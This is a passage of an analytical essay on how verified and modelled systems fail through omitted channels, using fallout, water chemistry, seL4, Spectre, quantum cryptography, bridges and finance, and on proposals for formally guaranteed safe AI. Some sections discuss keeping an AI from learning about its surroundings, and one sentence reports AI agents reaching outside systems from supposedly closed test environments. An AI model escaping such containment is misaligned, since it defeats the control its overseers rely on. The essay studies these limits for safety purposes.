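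Bravo's fireball pulverised about ten million tons of coral, coated it with radioactive material and carried it upwards. Within ten minutes, the top of the cloud was 75 miles wide and still growing. Much of the coral was too coarse to stay in the stratosphere and fell quickly. Some grains that landed on Rongelap Atoll were 500 micrometres across, about seven times the thickness of a human hair. The real source of the fallout was therefore about 100 miles wide instead of 15. Potentially lethal fallout reached the uninhabited northern islands of Rongelap, 110 miles from the explosion, within five hours, and dangerous amounts kept falling for another twelve. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation, and the task force had to evacuate three atolls.

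According to Kunkle and Ristvet, a yield close to the prediction would not have saved them. They compare Bravo with the 7-megaton Union test, whose cloud rose to 94,000 feet and was 45 miles wide after ten minutes, still three times the width of the cylinder in the model.

The fallout model predicted radiation on the islands but left out the route through the stratosphere. This omission comes close to being a wrong estimate, because one scientist had noticed the route. In July 1953 Harold Plank, who had directed the sampling of the 1952 clouds, reported possible fallout from the stratospheric part of the Mike cloud. The planners left it out because they reasoned that debris falling from there at the normal 5,000 feet an hour would take more than 12 hours to reach the ground and would no longer be dangerous. An auditor who read Plank's letter could have questioned that reasoning, but one who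 saw only the fallout map would have found no estimate of stratospheric fallout to question.

### Washington's change of disinfectant

The choice between disinfectants A and B closely resembles one that Washington's water authority faced, although the figures for A and B are invented. In 2000, the authority decided to replace free chlorine with chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia. *Lead-Chloramine Connection Strengthened* (Roberts, 2006) reports that the authority made this decision because of new federal limits on disinfection by-products. Chloramine forms less of the regulated by-products, so it was the safer choice on that measure.

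A comparison of by-products leaves out the pipes, and lead pipes connected many of the city's homes to the water main. Over decades, chlorine had helped to form a crust of lead dioxide inside these pipes. Lead dioxide hardly dissolves, so the crust kept most of the lead out of the water. Chloramine is a weaker oxidant, and without free chlorine the crust can turn into compounds that dissolve more easily. Michael Schock, a chemist at the US Environmental Protection Agency, proposed that the switch to chloramine had made the lead more soluble in this way. Old tap samples could not have shown how much this protection depended on chlorine, because the water had always contained it.

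By January 2004, the authority had found lead above 15 parts per billion, the level at which a utility has to act, in the tap water of more than 4,000 homes. Hundreds of homes had more than 300 parts per billion, and a few homes and one school had more than 5,000.

It took much longer to establish whether the lead had reached children's blood. The local health department looked for harm in 2004 and found no evidence of it, according to Science News' *Water-cleanup experiment caused lead poisoning*. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published its investigation in *Blood Lead Levels in Residents of Homes with Elevated Lead* (2004). In 2010, it added notices about the limitations of its methods and how it had communicated its findings. By then, congressional investigators had found that more children had elevated lead than officials had stated, as Leonnig reported in *More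 D.C. Kids Had Elevated Lead Than Stated* (2009).

Blood lead among the city's children had been falling for years and kept falling while the tap water was contaminated, so a city-wide average could improve even as the water poisoned some children. Marc Edwards, Simoni Triantafyllidou and Dana Best instead studied children who were 16 months or younger at the time. Babies drink a lot of water for their weight, especially if their parents make formula with it. The number of babies and toddlers with elevated blood lead had risen more than fourfold from the period before 2001, according to a summary of the study by the environmental advocacy group EWG.

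Scientists at the CDC later found an effect as well, reporting in *Association between children's blood lead levels, lead service lines, and water disinfection* (Brown, Raymond and colleagues, 2010) that children in homes with lead service pipes were at higher risk of elevated blood lead. The association was strongest in 2003, when the authority was using chloramine alone. The pipes remained a risk factor even when the city's water met the federal standard for lead.

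The comparison of by-products behind the decision left out lead. The authority's wider picture of the water system included lead, but not the disinfectant's effect on it. Because the authority routinely measured lead at people's taps, its samples revealed the problem, though only after people had been drinking the water.

### Undiscovered laws and unapplied ones

Neither accident depended on a law of nature that was still undiscovered. Coarse grains of coral fall faster than fine ones, and chemists understood oxidation long before 2000. Even in the disputed lithium story, the overlooked reaction belongs to ordinary nuclear physics. (Its rate is another matter. Physicists in the 1950s could not calculate such rates from basic theory and had to measure them.)

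A chemist in 1890 who tried to list every danger of uranium ore could not have included radioactivity, because Henri Becquerel only discovered it in 1896. Her list would have been incomplete however carefully she applied the science of her time.

If the relevant law is known, modellers can in principle avoid omitting it by deriving their model from physics instead of from past measurements. To protect against unknown laws, they need a reason to think that no undiscovered law matters for the system. The proposal to ground world models in fundamental physics (Level 4 on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues) offers both the derivation and the reason.

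### The argument for grounding models in physics

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics is unfinished and lacks, for example, an established theory of quantum gravity, but they consider quantum gravity's effects irrelevant to today's AI systems. They cite the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the laws underlying everyday life are completely known. He bases this on quantum field theory, which implies that if an undiscovered particle could noticeably affect ordinary atoms, collisions between ordinary particles should sometimes create it. Physicists have searched the results of such collisions very thoroughly, so any particle they have missed must be too heavy to appear at everyday energies, too short-lived, or too weakly interacting to make a difference.

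The accompanying requirement that the system stay inside the theory's domain may look circular, since engineers would be using the theory to predict whether the system will go where the theory fails. But as long as the system is inside the domain, the theory correctly predicts its next step, including a step that would take it outside. A proof that no step leads outside is therefore valid, provided that it starts from the true state of the world. (Physicists defend the safety of particle colliders differently, mainly by pointing to cosmic rays that have been causing similar collisions for billions of years.)

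This is a good argument about the laws themselves, but current theory is accurate for both tap water and nuclear explosions. The accidents fell outside much narrower sets of conditions. Bravo was not a test in which a 15-mile cylinder adequately described the source of local fallout, and Washington's water no longer contained free chlorine.

Level 4 addresses this by requiring a proof for each approximation. Engineers would build the model in layers, much as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms, and prove that each layer is a sound abstraction of the one below. Nobody could have proved that the stratosphere would hold Bravo's debris, because a detailed model of coarse coral grains would have shown them falling out. A Level 4 model would probably have exposed the error if its detailed layer had included the reef.

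An easier rule would be to keep the system within the conditions in which people have tested the coarse model. At the water plant, only A satisfies this rule. But the verifier has already rejected A, so the plant would have no approved disinfectant.

### Complexity and the starting state

Critics of formal verification for AI objected in 2024 that nobody can build formal world models for the threats that matter most. They argued that predicting what a new virus would do to people would require simulating the virus and an entire human body over several years. One of the most advanced cell simulations, published in 2022, covered 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a minimal set of genes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The critics also pointed to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal methods to check the onboard software for internal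 faults, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely.

They also objected that nobody can measure the initial conditions, meaning the state from which a prediction starts, in enough detail. In 2024, researchers published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, which took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of an entire brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes, and it would still record only the structure of the cells, not their activity.

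The objection about initial conditions is the more serious one for omitted channels. When a model is too complex to compute with, the engineers know they have no proof, but the verifier may well produce a proof from a wrong starting state. At the water plant, if an engineer had wrongly entered the pipes as plastic, the verifier would certify B even with a flawless simulation of the physics and chemistry.

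Dalrymple and colleagues, who concede that physical laws alone are not enough, give their remedy in a footnote. Engineers must infer initial and boundary conditions from observations, and should treat whatever remains unknown conservatively, using both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. The critics complained that such a large problem deserves more than a footnote, but the suggestion works well in simple cases. Let $q$ be the probability that the town has pipes that react with B. The chance of harm under B is then

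$$0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.3 \times q = 0.001 + 0.2997q.$$

This stays within the limit of 0.01 only if $q$ is at most about 0.03, so engineers must be at least 97 percent sure that the pipes are harmless to get B certified. If they give no probability and treat both kinds of pipe as possible, the worst case is 0.3007, and the verifier rejects B again. They can do this without a map of the pipes, but leaving the pipes out of the model has the same effect as setting $q$ to zero.

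Supporters of the scheme similarly answer the objection about complexity by saying that a model can be sound without being exact. To show that a virus cannot infect people, for example, they would compare each protein in the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells, and check that no pair lets the virus in. Each comparison involves only a tiny patch of cell membrane, so they would not need to simulate a whole body. The method would also reject some useful gene therapies, a drawback its supporters accept.

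This answers the demand for a whole-body simulation, but the guarantee covers only one way a DNA sequence could cause harm. The sequence could also code for a toxin that acts outside cells, or belong to a virus that destroys wheat, and neither has to enter a human cell to do enormous damage.

Some supporters would settle for a proof that a DNA synthesis machine can only make sequences on an approved list. This is more achievable because the proof has to describe only the machine, not human biology. But a biosafety board would decide which sequences are safe, so the machine could still make a sequence that causes harm in a way the board's members did not know about.

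Supporters also want engineers to monitor the system while it runs, and to switch to a trusted backup if measurements differ from the model's predictions. Washington's tap samples eventually revealed the lead, and the authority could change its treatment. At Bikini, monitoring could speed up the evacuation, but nobody could undo the fallout.

Dalrymple and colleagues extend their point that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world. They argue that if nobody can make a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any other method either. That may be true of guarantees, but some assumptions have much more evidence behind them than others. If a plant's operators keep using A, they assume that the pipes will go on behaving as they have for years, and they have records to support this. If they switch to B, they assume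 that the new disinfectant will change nothing important except the by-products, and they have no records of B. An AI system that searches for new designs will often propose actions like the switch to B, and search has already produced electronic circuits that depend on physical effects their designers never modelled.

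## Side channels in systems that were proved correct

Formal proof has its best chance of working on software, because engineers build computers to behave like a simple mathematical machine. This abstract machine has a memory and a list of instructions, each of which changes the memory in a defined way. A proof that a program is correct is a proof about the abstract machine. The real machine also takes time, draws power, gives off heat and occasionally flips a bit by accident.

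A *side channel* is a physical effect of a device, such as timing or power use, that carries information outside the device's specified interface. A program that checks passwords may output only "yes" or "no", but if the check takes longer for some guesses than for others, the delay also reveals information about the password.

Researchers have now tested and attacked enough proved systems to show which failures the proofs prevented and where the remaining ones came from.

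### What the seL4 proofs cover

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. In 2009, its developers completed a machine-checked proof that its C code behaves exactly as its specification describes. For some versions, later proofs extend this to the binary code that the processor runs. They also show that the kernel stops programs from changing each other's data without permission (integrity) or learning each other's secrets (confidentiality).

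The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. The project is describing its own product, but it also acknowledges small defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what those classes are. On ARM processors, the proofs take for granted about 340 lines of assembly code, as well as about 1,200 lines that start the kernel up. They assume that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. For one part of the argument, about how the kernel's own memory accesses work, the proof checker cannot force the developers to list every necessary condition, so users have to trust that they did.

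The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model contains every relevant information channel, which the developers say is false. To prove confidentiality, they compare two runs of the system that differ at the start only in a secret held by one program. If a second program cannot tell the runs apart, it has learned nothing about the secret. But in the model, the second program can observe only stored data, not how long anything takes, so two runs that store the same data at different speeds count as the same run. The theorem is valid, but it covers storage channels and not timing channels.

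The developers have written down the assumption that the model contains every channel, but that doesn't help an auditor find the missing ones.

### Spectre and the processor's hidden state

When a processor reaches a branch in a program before it has computed which path to take, it often predicts the path and continues. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results and restores its earlier state. This technique, called *speculative execution*, makes computers much faster. The abstract machine does not include the discarded work.

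On the real machine, the discarded work can leave traces, for example in the caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. *Spectre Attacks* (2018), by Paul Kocher and colleagues, showed that such traces can reveal private information. The paper notes that people had previously assumed that wrong guesses did not affect security, because the processor undoes them.

Many programming languages check each attempt to read memory and block the forbidden ones. Browsers relied on these checks to run code from untrusted websites in the same memory space as private data. For some languages, computer scientists had also proved that a program which passes the checks never reads what it shouldn't. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019), a study by Google engineers, concluded that speculative execution defeats all confidentiality enforced by languages on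 the hardware of the time. In speculative execution, the processor guesses which instructions come next, and a wrong guess can make it briefly perform a read that the check forbids. Earlier side channels had exposed only computations that took place, so engineers could protect the few programs that handled secrets, such as encryption. Spectre attacks, which exploit the forbidden reads, endangered any data in memory, even data that no program was using.

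Mcilroy and colleagues describe the problem with a map $R$ from the processor's hidden states to the states that programs are supposed to see. The processor is correct if its hidden steps, seen through $R$, match the steps of the abstract machine. Many hidden states can share one visible state:

$$R(\mu) = R(\mu') = \sigma.$$

For example, $\mu$ and $\mu'$ may differ only in what the cache holds. If a specification is written in terms of visible states, either both satisfy it or neither does. But the next instruction may run faster from $\mu$ than from $\mu'$, and a program with access to a clock can measure the difference. A processor can therefore meet its specification and still leak information. For this reason, McIlroy and colleagues regard the vulnerabilities as flaws in processor design rather than bugs.

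They tried to protect V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Stopping speculation at every branch made a standard benchmark 2.8 times slower and protected against only one variant of the attack. A faster method, which slowed the benchmark by 19 percent, replaced sensitive values with harmless ones whenever the processor had mispredicted a branch. They sketched a proof that this method works in a model that includes speculation. They found no effective software defence against another variant.

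Defences like this one consist of extra calculations that have no effect on the abstract machine. An engineer working on V8 later added an optimisation that accidentally removed some of these calculations. Chrome's developers eventually stopped relying on the language for this kind of protection and put different websites in separate processes, which the hardware keeps apart.

### Bringing time into the model

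Operating systems already protect each program's memory from other programs. In *Time Protection*, Ge (2018) argued that they should also prevent information from leaking between programs through timing, and built a version of seL4 that did so. The kernel divides some caches between programs and resets the other shared parts of the processor whenever it switches from one program to another. Since the reset might take longer after some programs than others, the kernel always waits as long as the slowest reset could take.

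In *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), Gernot Heiser, Gerwin Klein and Toby Murray then asked whether anybody could prove that this works. They acknowledged that the existing seL4 verification "has no concept of time", but argued that a proof is possible if hardware makers accept a new contract that lets the operating system divide or reset everything that programs share. Mainstream processors didn't meet that condition, so researchers added a reset instruction to an open-source design. Wistoff, Heiser and Benini report in *fence.t.s* (2024) that a version for faster and more complicated processors closes the timing channels and reduces performance by 1.0 percent.

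Manufacturers do not publish enough detail about their processors to model timing precisely, and a complete model would be too complicated to reason about. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) gives a proof that doesn't need to predict how long anything takes. For each program, the proof uses the set of all memory addresses that the program might touch, including many that it never will. It requires this set to stay inside the program's own share of the memory, and then considers every possible order in which the processor might access those addresses.

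Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of conservative overapproximation, but Buckley and colleagues also show that it does not automatically protect secrets. Suppose a specification allows a random-number generator to return any integer. A program that always returns somebody's secret number meets this specification, because the secret is an integer. Secrecy depends on whether behaviour *varies* with the secret, and a model that allows everything can hide that variation. A sound overapproximation is therefore not enough for a world model to rule out leaks.

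Writing the proof also exposed a mistake in Ge's design, which loaded some shared kernel data into the caches in advance to make later access times predictable. Buckley and colleagues realised that this puts the caches into a known state only if one also knows the manufacturer's rule for replacing old data. In a separate test, they measured a leak of 9.6 thousandths of a bit through a shared copy of the kernel. When each program had its own copy, the measurement fell to 0.1 thousandths, no more than they would expect from sampling error.

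The theorem shows that a kernel protects against timing leaks if the kernel's model meets certain requirements and the hardware satisfies the contract. It covers a single processor core and leaves out heat, power use, radio waves and sound. In 2023, the team had not yet connected it to seL4's C code, and the programme of the seL4 Summit (2026) still described the verification as ongoing, though a new approach had removed the main obstacle. Computer scientists had found a way to model this known channel within about five years of Ge's proposal, but the proof for the real kernel was still unfinished after eight.

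### Where the remaining bugs lay

Besides side channels, a proved system can fail through more ordinary errors where the proved part meets everything else. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems, each with a machine-checked proof: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These systems keep copies of the same data consistent across several servers. The researchers read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

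| Where the bug was | Number | An assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi: a client's whole request arrives in one piece |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet: the tools always report a crash of the prover |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet: the specification requires the server to carry out each request only once |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

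Chapar's proof, for instance, assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. The IronFleet specification failed more quietly. Its server did remove duplicate requests, but the specification didn't demand it. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the altered program still passed verification. (IronFleet's developers disagreed that this was a bug, because they understood the promised property differently.)

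The researchers searched the verified protocols for more than eight months without finding an error. Users of four comparable unverified systems had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the bug counts, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Their study also excluded the operating system and the hardware, so it could not have found bugs there. In the parts it did examine, every bug was in the connecting code, the specifications or the auxiliary tools, which came to only a few hundred lines per component.

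The C compiler CompCert, which has a proof that it translates programs into machine code correctly, had a similar history. By 2011, researchers had spent three years testing compilers with randomly generated programs and had reported 325 bugs across eleven compilers. In CompCert, they found six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in an unverified part that handles the program before the proved translation begins. Two more arose because CompCert's model of a processor left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, but another tool caught the oversized numbers before any program ran. The researchers found no errors in the middle part of CompCert after about six years of processor time, although they found errors in that part of every other compiler they tested. The seL4 project quotes this result as evidence for the value of proofs. CompCert's main developer responded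 to the bug reports by verifying more of the code.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) quotes a programmer who tested a data-compression program that had been verified in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. With help from the AI model Claude, he ran the program 105 million times and found no memory errors in its own code, but he found two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered. The original post, on kirancodes.me, describes one of them, a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs.

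There is one claim that a proof itself was wrong. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) alleges three bugs in the verified code of a cryptography library made by the company Cryspen, two in the mathematical specification and one in a correctness proof. The two companies are in a public dispute, and this is one side's account. If it is right, the bug in the proof is an exception to the pattern.

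A proof can work as intended and still cover only a small share of the danger. The critics who compared AI verification with the Perseverance rover illustrated this with rough figures. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes around 20 percent of the risk to software. If the software were perfect and nothing else changed, about 40 percent of missions would still fail. Similarly, if engineers at the water plant proved that the control software doses disinfectant B exactly as specified, the yearly chance of harm would still be 0.3007.

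### Quantum key distribution

Cryptographers had the same difficulty with a proof based on the laws of physics. *Quantum key distribution*, which Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard proposed in 1984, lets two people create a secret key by exchanging single particles of light. An eavesdropper who intercepts and measures the particles disturbs them, which causes errors that the two people can detect by comparing a sample of their results. By 2000, theorists had proved that if the error rate is low enough, the two people can extract a key that is secure even against an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power.

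The proofs used an idealised description of the light detectors, in which no outsider can control how a detector responds. In 2010, Lars Lydersen, Vadim Makarov and colleagues showed that this assumption was false for two commercial systems. An eavesdropper could control the detectors and learn the entire key without causing the errors that the users were looking for. The attack was possible because the detectors were more complicated than their description, and it did not contradict the theorem about single particles or the laws of quantum physics.

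Manufacturers could correct the description and add countermeasures, but the detectors might have another unknown property that an eavesdropper could exploit. Theorists therefore looked for proofs that required fewer assumptions about the equipment. In 2012, Hoi-Kwong Lo, Marcos Curty and Bing Qi published a protocol that remains secure even if the eavesdropper operates the detectors, although the users still have to trust their light sources. *Device-independent* protocols drop that requirement too, and treat each user's equipment as a sealed box.

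The users test the boxes with a game. In each round, one box receives a random bit $x$ and the other a random bit $y$. Without communicating, the boxes must answer with bits $a$ and $b$. They win if the answers differ when $x = y = 1$, or if the answers match in any of the other three cases. If each box's answers were prepared in advance, the boxes could win all of the first three cases only if all the prepared answers were equal, and they would then lose the fourth. Such boxes can therefore win at most 75 percent of the time on average. Boxes that share entangled quantum particles can win up to about 85 percent. If the users' boxes win clearly more than 75 percent of their rounds, the answers can't all have existed beforehand, so no eavesdropper can have a complete copy of them. The users can calculate from the winning rate how much an eavesdropper might know, without any description of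 what is inside the boxes.

This is hard in practice, because the boxes must win the game often enough even though particles of light easily get lost. In 2022, a team at Oxford produced a key of roughly 95,000 bits in about eight hours, using two trapped ions about two metres apart. The same year, a group in Munich achieved a high enough winning rate with atoms 400 metres apart, but the rounds ran too slowly to collect the data for a key. In 2026, a Chinese team reported results good enough for a key over 100 kilometres of optical fibre, assuming an unlimited number of rounds. With a realistic number, they showed this only for 11 kilometres.

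The security proof for these protocols still assumes that quantum theory is correct, that the random bits are independent of the boxes, and that the users can trust the ordinary computers that process the results. It also assumes that nothing leaves the two laboratories except the messages the protocol calls for. A box with a hidden transmitter could win the game fairly and then broadcast the key. The proof no longer depends on how a detector works, but like the seL4 confidentiality proof, it depends on the absence of side channels.

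### Channels into a computation

Once someone had identified cache timing or detector behaviour as a problem, researchers could often add it to their models or write a proof that didn't depend on it. They had no comparable way to deal with unidentified channels. In *Side-channels*, davidad argues that one kind of channel can be dealt with even if nobody has identified it.

davidad distinguishes channels *out of* a computation from channels *into* it. Someone near a computer can use a clock, a microphone or another instrument to find out what is happening inside, and davidad agrees with the usual view that nobody can block all such channels out. To see why channels into the computation are different, suppose an AI system is a mathematical function $f$ that a computer applies to an input $x$. Every computer that calculates $f(x)$ correctly gets the same result, whether it is in a laboratory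 on Earth or in a universe with different physics. The result therefore cannot depend on the computer's surroundings except through $x$. However intelligent the system is, it cannot learn about human psychology or viruses from the heat of the room or the timing of its own processor.

As in the proof about merged states, an AI system that receives the same input in two worlds cannot adapt its behaviour to the world it is in.

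davidad sets two conditions. First, the training data must not give the facts away. They should be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds made of other chemicals had built the AI. Games of Go that a system plays against itself meet this condition, and large collections of text from the internet clearly do not. Second, the computation must be *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always leads to the same result. The system can have no clock, network connection or source of random numbers, and its memory should correct its own errors.

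One commenter objected that Spectre lets a program inside a sandbox learn about its surroundings. davidad replied that the program needs something nondeterministic to do this, such as a clock, and that his second condition removes it. The commenter answered that a program might find an unexpected source of nondeterminism to use as a clock, and that nobody has a complete list of those sources. He also found the argument somewhat circular, since a perfectly deterministic computation obviously lets in no outside information.

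The objection is fair, but davidad's proposal still helps, because engineers only have to make sure that the machine computes $f$, rather than name every channel into the computation. They can test this by running the same calculation on different machines in different places and comparing the results bit by bit. The comparison would reveal any outside influence that changed some results and not others, but not one that affected all the machines equally. Blockchains already depend on this kind of agreement, because thousands of computers have to get identical results from the same program. AI training is harder to make deterministic, since it uses many processors at once, but davidad believes that developers could do it without a noticeable loss of speed.

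He also says that random memory errors occur between 0.2 and 20 times per billion device-hours in large computing clusters. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took roughly 1 to 3 million device-hours, so one would expect between 0.0002 and 0.06 errors over the whole run. Much larger training runs would have more errors, but an error caused by a cosmic ray carries almost no useful information about life on Earth.

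Another commenter noticed that even a deterministic result can contain clues about the computer. Computers round numbers, so the last digits of a long sum can depend on how the machine divided up the work. If eight processor cores each added an eighth of the list, the rounding may reveal that. davidad answered that aliens would probably also choose binary arithmetic, but the commenter pointed out that every smaller design decision reveals a few more bits. These clues are about computers, not viruses, so they don't refute davidad's main claim, but they show that $f$ itself can carry information about the people who designed it.

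Most current AI systems meet neither condition, because they learn from human text and often work with live tools. In 2026, AI agents reached outside systems from test environments that their developers had believed to be closed. Even a system that met both conditions would produce an output that someone would presumably want to use. davidad accepts that if the output reaches people, it could influence them in ways that are hard to prevent or even notice.

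## People and institutions that react to the system

People often change their behaviour when they encounter a new system. In discussing the limits of testing, Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they get used to them. If so, a million safe test miles among cautious drivers are weak evidence of safety after those drivers have adapted. The example applies equally to a world model in which human driving is a fixed input.

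A reaction can also feed back into whatever caused it. Suppose people react to a disturbance of size $x$ in a way that adds $gx$ to it, and then react to the addition in the same proportion. The total is

$$x + gx + g^2x + \dots = \frac{x}{1-g} \quad \text{if } 0 \le g < 1.$$

If $g$ is 0.5, the reaction doubles the disturbance, and if $g$ is 0.9, it makes the disturbance ten times as large. If $g$ is 1 or more, the disturbance grows until something outside the formula stops it. A modeller who treats behaviour as fixed in effect sets $g$ to zero. The resulting error is small while $g$ is small, so a model can predict well for years and then fail when more people use the system and $g$ rises.

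### Walkers on the Millennium Bridge

London's Millennium Bridge, a slender footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. Up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, with as many as 2,000 on it at once. When it was crowded, it swayed so far from side to side that many people held on to the balustrades. It closed two days later.

According to *Introducing the Millennium Bridge*, the designers used a complex mathematical model to predict the bridge's behaviour, and its up-and-down movements matched their predictions. But bridge engineers at the time paid little attention to sideways loads. A walker pushes sideways only about a tenth as hard as downwards, and engineers assumed that many people walking out of step would have a negligible sideways effect. That assumption did not account for how people walk when the deck moves under them.

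The engineering firm Arup tested people walking on moving surfaces in two university laboratories and then tested crowds on London's Millennium Bridge. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an article in Ingenia by two Arup engineers, reports that the average sideways force from a walker was proportional to the sideways velocity of the deck, $F = kV$, and pushed the deck in the direction it was already moving. Walkers therefore counteracted the bridge's *damping*, the loss of energy that makes a sway die away.

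Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, write the total damping with $N$ walkers as

$$c_T = c_0 + N\bar\sigma,$$

where $c_0$ is the damping of the empty bridge and $\bar\sigma$ is the average contribution of one walker, which is usually negative. The total reaches zero at the critical number $N_{crit} = -c_0/\bar\sigma$. Below it, the walkers put back a fraction $N/N_{crit}$ of the energy that the damping removes, and this fraction has the role of $g$. The critical number in tests on the bridge was about 165. By the formula, 150 walkers would cancel 91 percent of the damping, but every sway would still die away. With 180, each sway would grow until people could no longer walk normally. The Arup engineers concluded that a bridge's good record with smaller crowds is no guide to its behaviour above the critical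 number.

Why walkers push in this way is disputed. Arup's engineers thought that people find it more comfortable to walk in time with the sway. Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues (2005), in *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge*, turned this idea into a model by adapting mathematics developed for fireflies and neurons. In their model, the bridge pulls each walker's steps towards its own rhythm, and in the simplest case swaying and walking in step begin together when the crowd reaches

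$$N_c = \frac{4\zeta}{\pi}\,\frac{K}{G\,C\,P(\Omega_0)}.$$

Here $\zeta$ measures the damping, $K$ is the bridge's stiffness, $G$ is a walker's greatest sideways force, $C$ is the walkers' sensitivity to the sway, and $P(\Omega_0)$ measures how common it is for people's natural rhythm to match the bridge's. With the values Strogatz and colleagues list, the formula gives about 149 walkers, which is close to the number in the tests. But Strogatz and colleagues had estimated $C$ from crowd tests on the same bridge, so the agreement is only weak evidence for their explanation.

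Belykh and colleagues argue that a bridge's sway causes people to walk in step, rather than the reverse. (Allan McRobie co-wrote both papers.) They reviewed reports on almost 30 bridges and found little evidence that people's footsteps had synchronised. On the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, a crowd set off two sideways movements at once, and neither matched the average walking rhythm. In their explanation, two people who are out of step push sideways with equal and opposite force as they put their feet down. If the deck then moves left, one person's leg leans further and pushes harder, while the other's leans less and pushes more weakly. The pushes no longer cancel, and on average the net push is to the left, the direction the deck is moving.

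Arup could design the repair without settling who was right about why people walked as they did. It had measured the relation between force and velocity, and from that it could calculate how much damping the bridge needed. The original damping was only around 1 percent of critical damping, the level at which a structure returns to rest without swinging, according to Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000). Arup designed dampers that would raise it to more than 20 percent and cope with two people per square metre, a denser crowd than on the opening day.

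The designers' model included the deck's sideways movement but left out the route through the walkers' reaction to it. A crowd of demonstrators had already made the Auckland Harbour Bridge sway in 1975, but few bridge engineers knew about such cases. Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*, warned that a large enough crowd could do this to any bridge that naturally sways sideways fewer than about 1.3 times a second.

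### Traders who held the same positions

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund whose partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, winners of the 1997 Nobel prize in economics. It looked for pairs of similar assets with different prices, bought the cheaper one and bet against the more expensive one. The price differences were small, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the trades worthwhile. At the start of 1998, it had a little under $5 billion of its own capital and about $125 billion in assets.

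Its risk models relied on past price movements and on diversification, since trades in different countries and markets seemed unlikely to lose money together. The typical swing in a portfolio of 20 equal trades is about 4.5 times the swing in a single trade if the trades move independently, but 20 times if they all move together.

LTCM's success had led banks and other funds to copy its trades. In August 1998, Russia defaulted on part of its debt, and traders who had lost money sold what they could. Many of them held the same positions as LTCM, so trades that had little to do with Russia or with each other lost money at the same time. LTCM lost more than $500 million on 21 August alone and over 40 percent of its capital that month. In September, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together financial firms, 14 of which put in about $3.6 billion to prevent LTCM's collapse.

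Borrowing makes this kind of feedback strong. For example, a simplified fund might have $5 billion in capital and $125 billion in assets, 25 times its capital. If the assets lose 1 percent of their value, the fund loses $1.25 billion, a quarter of its capital. To return to the same ratio, it must sell $30 billion of assets, leaving $93.75 billion against $3.75 billion in capital. If these sales lower the price by another 0.2 percent, $g$ is 0.2, and a 1 percent fall becomes about 1.25 percent. If five such funds hold the same assets, their combined sales lower the price by another 1 percent, $g$ is 1, and the fall sustains itself. A risk manager who knows everything about one fund still cannot calculate $g$ without knowing what the others hold.

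One of LTCM's partners later said that a crash becomes more likely when many traders take on the same financial risk, whereas selling more hurricane insurance does not make a hurricane more likely. It is hard to establish how much of the loss came from copied trades, because investors everywhere were also moving their money into safer assets. Excessive borrowing certainly contributed, but it would have been less dangerous if no other fund had held the same positions.

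### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made a general argument against models that treat people's reactions as fixed. He argued that the statistical relationships in such models depend on people's expectations, which change when a government changes its policy. A relationship estimated under the old policy may therefore be useless for predicting the effects of a new one.

His best-known target was the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment is 5 percent when inflation is what people expect, and falls by half a percentage point for each point of unexpected inflation. With $\pi$ for inflation and $\pi^e$ for expected inflation, the unemployment rate is

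$$u = 5 - 0.5(\pi - \pi^e).$$

Suppose that while people expect 2 percent inflation, unemployment is 5 percent in years with 2 percent inflation and 4 percent in years with 4 percent inflation. A government that extrapolates from these data will predict that 6 percent inflation would lower unemployment to 3 percent. But if it keeps inflation at 6 percent, people will come to expect it, and unemployment will return to 5 percent. More data from the earlier years would only have made the government more confident in its wrong prediction.

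Lucas wanted economists to model the things that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and to derive behaviour from them. This works only if the new policy does not change those things. An AI system that talks to people may change their preferences as well as their behaviour.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a mathematical treatment of predictions that influence what they predict. Write $\theta$ for the parameters of a predictive model and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the probability distribution of the data when people act on its predictions. The loss $\ell(Z;\theta)$ measures the model's error on a data point $Z$. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that it brings about:

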